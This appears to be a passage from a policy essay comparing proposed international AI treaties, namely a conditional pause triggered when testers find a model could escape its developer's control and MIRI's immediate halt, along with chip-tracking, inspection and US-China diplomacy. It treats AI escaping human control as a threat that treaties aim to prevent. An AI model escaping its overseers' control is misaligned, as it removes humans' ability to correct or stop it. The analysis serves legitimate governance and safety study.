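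Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need proof of danger, and wants tests hard enough that a model's success would persuade the public of that danger. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to prove safety, as they do in other dangerous industries, although they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Only their approach would stop development when neither danger nor safety has been proven.

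Some researchers doubt that a treaty is feasible in the near future. They would start with voluntary standards and declarations, which might make one possible later. Another option is a framework convention, in which governments agree on broad aims first and negotiate detailed protocols later, as they did for climate change. Robert Trager and others would add a trade incentive by having certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

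### The day the trigger is met

Suppose the American institute tests a new American model and finds that it could escape its developer's control. Suppose also that American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated a lead of about that length.

The institute works for the government that is about to lose this lead. Officials could ask for another round of tests or keep the finding secret. The treaty sets no deadline for telling other members. Foreign institutes could not easily check the result themselves, because the most intrusive tests may require security clearance and be possible only in the developer's home country. According to the review, institutes will therefore probably need a way to accept each other's results. The review doesn't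 cover what should happen if they disagree.

The American government would next have to order the company to stop. It would need a domestic law authorizing this, and the company might challenge the order in court. The treaty's terms include no penalty for a government that delays or refuses. Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the authors work, announced the paper in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. One reader commented there, doubting that dominant countries would give up their advantage and comparing them to large polluters, which have resisted meaningful limits on carbon.

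As written, the treaty's pause order covers only the model that an institute has judged too dangerous, so Chinese developers with weaker models could continue. After six months they would match the paused model. If the Chinese institutes then made the same finding, both countries would have to stop, and the United States would have lost its lead. If they did not, and the American pause lasted a year, China would be six months ahead when it ended.

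An earlier outline of the treaty avoided this problem. Every member would have halted all potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control, so the leader would have kept its lead. But China would then have had to stop because of an American finding about a model that Chinese experts had never examined. Chinese officials might suspect the United States of declaring an emergency to preserve its advantage, or of continuing its training in secret.

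They would therefore want proof of the American halt. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to check, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices built into chips, which need more research. But the most feasible methods mostly show where the chips are, not how they are being used. A data centre that has stopped training a dangerous model may keep serving customers with an older one, and it will use a lot of power either way.

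*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how inspectors might verify a halt to AI development. The draft calls for an immediate halt, but the same methods could verify a later one. Inspectors would work inside data centres, using tamper-proof cameras and measuring power use and network traffic. They could rerun an operator's declared computations to check that the declaration was true. They could also limit how quickly chips exchange data, so that the chips could still run models for customers but not train a large one. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check.

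A government might also have an undeclared data centre. Under the same draft, a majority of a 15-member council could order a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would then have to open the site within 24 hours. The country could hardly remove thousands of chips in that time, especially with officials watching the exits, but it could erase records or send a model's weights elsewhere. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country.

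Under the draft, a government would also have to acknowledge a complaint against it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the council could step in. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has neither a timetable nor a body to settle disputes, and a government that wanted to keep training could exploit both omissions.

A government could open every data centre to inspectors and still keep a copy of the dangerous model. The treaty would pause the model's development, but its terms do not address the use of existing copies. Inspectors would find that use harder to detect than a large training run.

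### A halt that starts now

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement that would avoid much of this by halting progress towards superintelligence immediately, possibly for decades. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

| | Conditional treaty | MIRI's immediate halt |
|---|---|---|
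| Training | Continues under supervision until institutes find an unacceptable risk | No runs above 10²⁴ operations; those above 10²² need approval and monitoring |
| Chips | Reports on sales and cloud use, with inspections | Groups larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in monitored sites |
| Research | No restrictions | Restrictions on work that advances general AI or weakens verification |
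| Who decides | AI safety institutes | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| Possible conditions for ending | None stated | Years of success in safety research, agreement on methods, and controls on misuse, among others |

The training limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times as much compute as the limit allows. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train a new one with that much compute.

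The chip limit is strict too, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about two years to reach the training limit, so a hidden cluster of that size would not be an immediate danger. But the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. If that continued, about five chips could do the same work after one year and a single chip after three, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers.

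For this reason, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, though it would still allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so inspectors could interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers to come forward.

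Scher and colleagues also argue against delaying a pause. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a later pause may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments will have to control every computer that could run it, which requires more intrusive inspection than controlling training. By then there will also be more chips to find, and some governments may have built secret data centres.

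These are good reasons to stop early, but they don't make it easier for countries to agree to an early halt. The United States would give up its lead, and every member would forgo useful AI and open sensitive sites to inspection. If the danger turned out to be small, the world would have lost years of progress for little benefit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025.

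The companion draft treaty would go further by letting members, as a last resort, sabotage or attack data centres used to pursue superintelligence, including those in countries that had never signed. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated is unlikely to accept that.

Signing the conditional treaty would be easier, because governments could go on developing AI. But when the trigger was met, they would have to agree on the finding, stop a powerful company and verify that their rivals had stopped too. The model's value would give them a reason to delay. Under the MIRI draft's size limits, they would at least not have to agree on a finding. Critics who compare a conditional pause to a race to the brink have a stronger case if nobody has prepared to stop.

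### Monitoring now and halting later

A treaty could require monitoring as soon as governments sign it and delay only the halt until the trigger is met. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their agreement that would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. The companion draft mentions smaller steps that would keep a future shutdown possible, but its authors recommend against taking only those steps because they consider the situation already out of hand.

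In a combined treaty, governments could use that draft's deadlines for tracking chips. They would have 120 days to bring large groups of chips into declared sites and register them. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Large training runs could continue, but inspectors would already be in the data centres when an institute reported a dangerous model.

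If governments waited until the trigger was met to start counting chips, the 120 days needed for the count would be part of the delay before a verified halt. Counting the chips earlier would remove those 120 days, and if capability doubles every four months, negotiators could then set the trigger about twice as high.

The halt could be a much lower limit on training compute that took effect when the trigger was met. The companion draft lets the head of its proposed agency lower such a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the lower limit would lapse unless a majority of the council approved it. A conditional treaty could reverse this default, as the Iran sanctions mechanism did, so that the lower limit stayed until the council voted to lift it.

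The treaty would still have to settle who controls that vote. The companion draft's council would give neither the United States nor China a veto, which neither seems likely to accept. Either country could presumably block a decision on MIRI's council of two. If lifting the halt needed both votes, a country that expected to fall behind could prolong the halt indefinitely, so the treaty would need conditions for ending it that both sides could check.

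Monitoring also has drawbacks for governments, even if the trigger is never met. In the earlier invented example, the sceptic expected to come out 2.5 units ahead by signing. A government with the same expectations would refuse to sign if it expected to lose more than that from monitoring. It might worry that monitoring would expose military secrets or show its rival exactly how far behind it was. A minimum-participation rule that named both countries could at least ensure that neither opened its data centres alone.

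The larger difficulty is that monitoring becomes less effective as research reduces the number of chips that dangerous models need. If several years pass before the trigger is met, the treaty may have a complete register of large data centres when dangerous models can be built without them. Negotiators would have to improve verification quickly, or restrict some research before the halt, which would make the treaty harder to sign.

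Even so, combining a conditional treaty with early verification seems better than leaving verification until the trigger is met. Governments could test inspection methods and argue about access while the stakes are lower. They would also find out whether their rivals were willing to let inspectors in, long before either side had to give up a valuable model.

### What the United States and China have agreed

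So far the US and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which they announced in September 2026 (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They have also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could help their testers understand each other's findings.

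When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be good but did not define them, according to Trump's account in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's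 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
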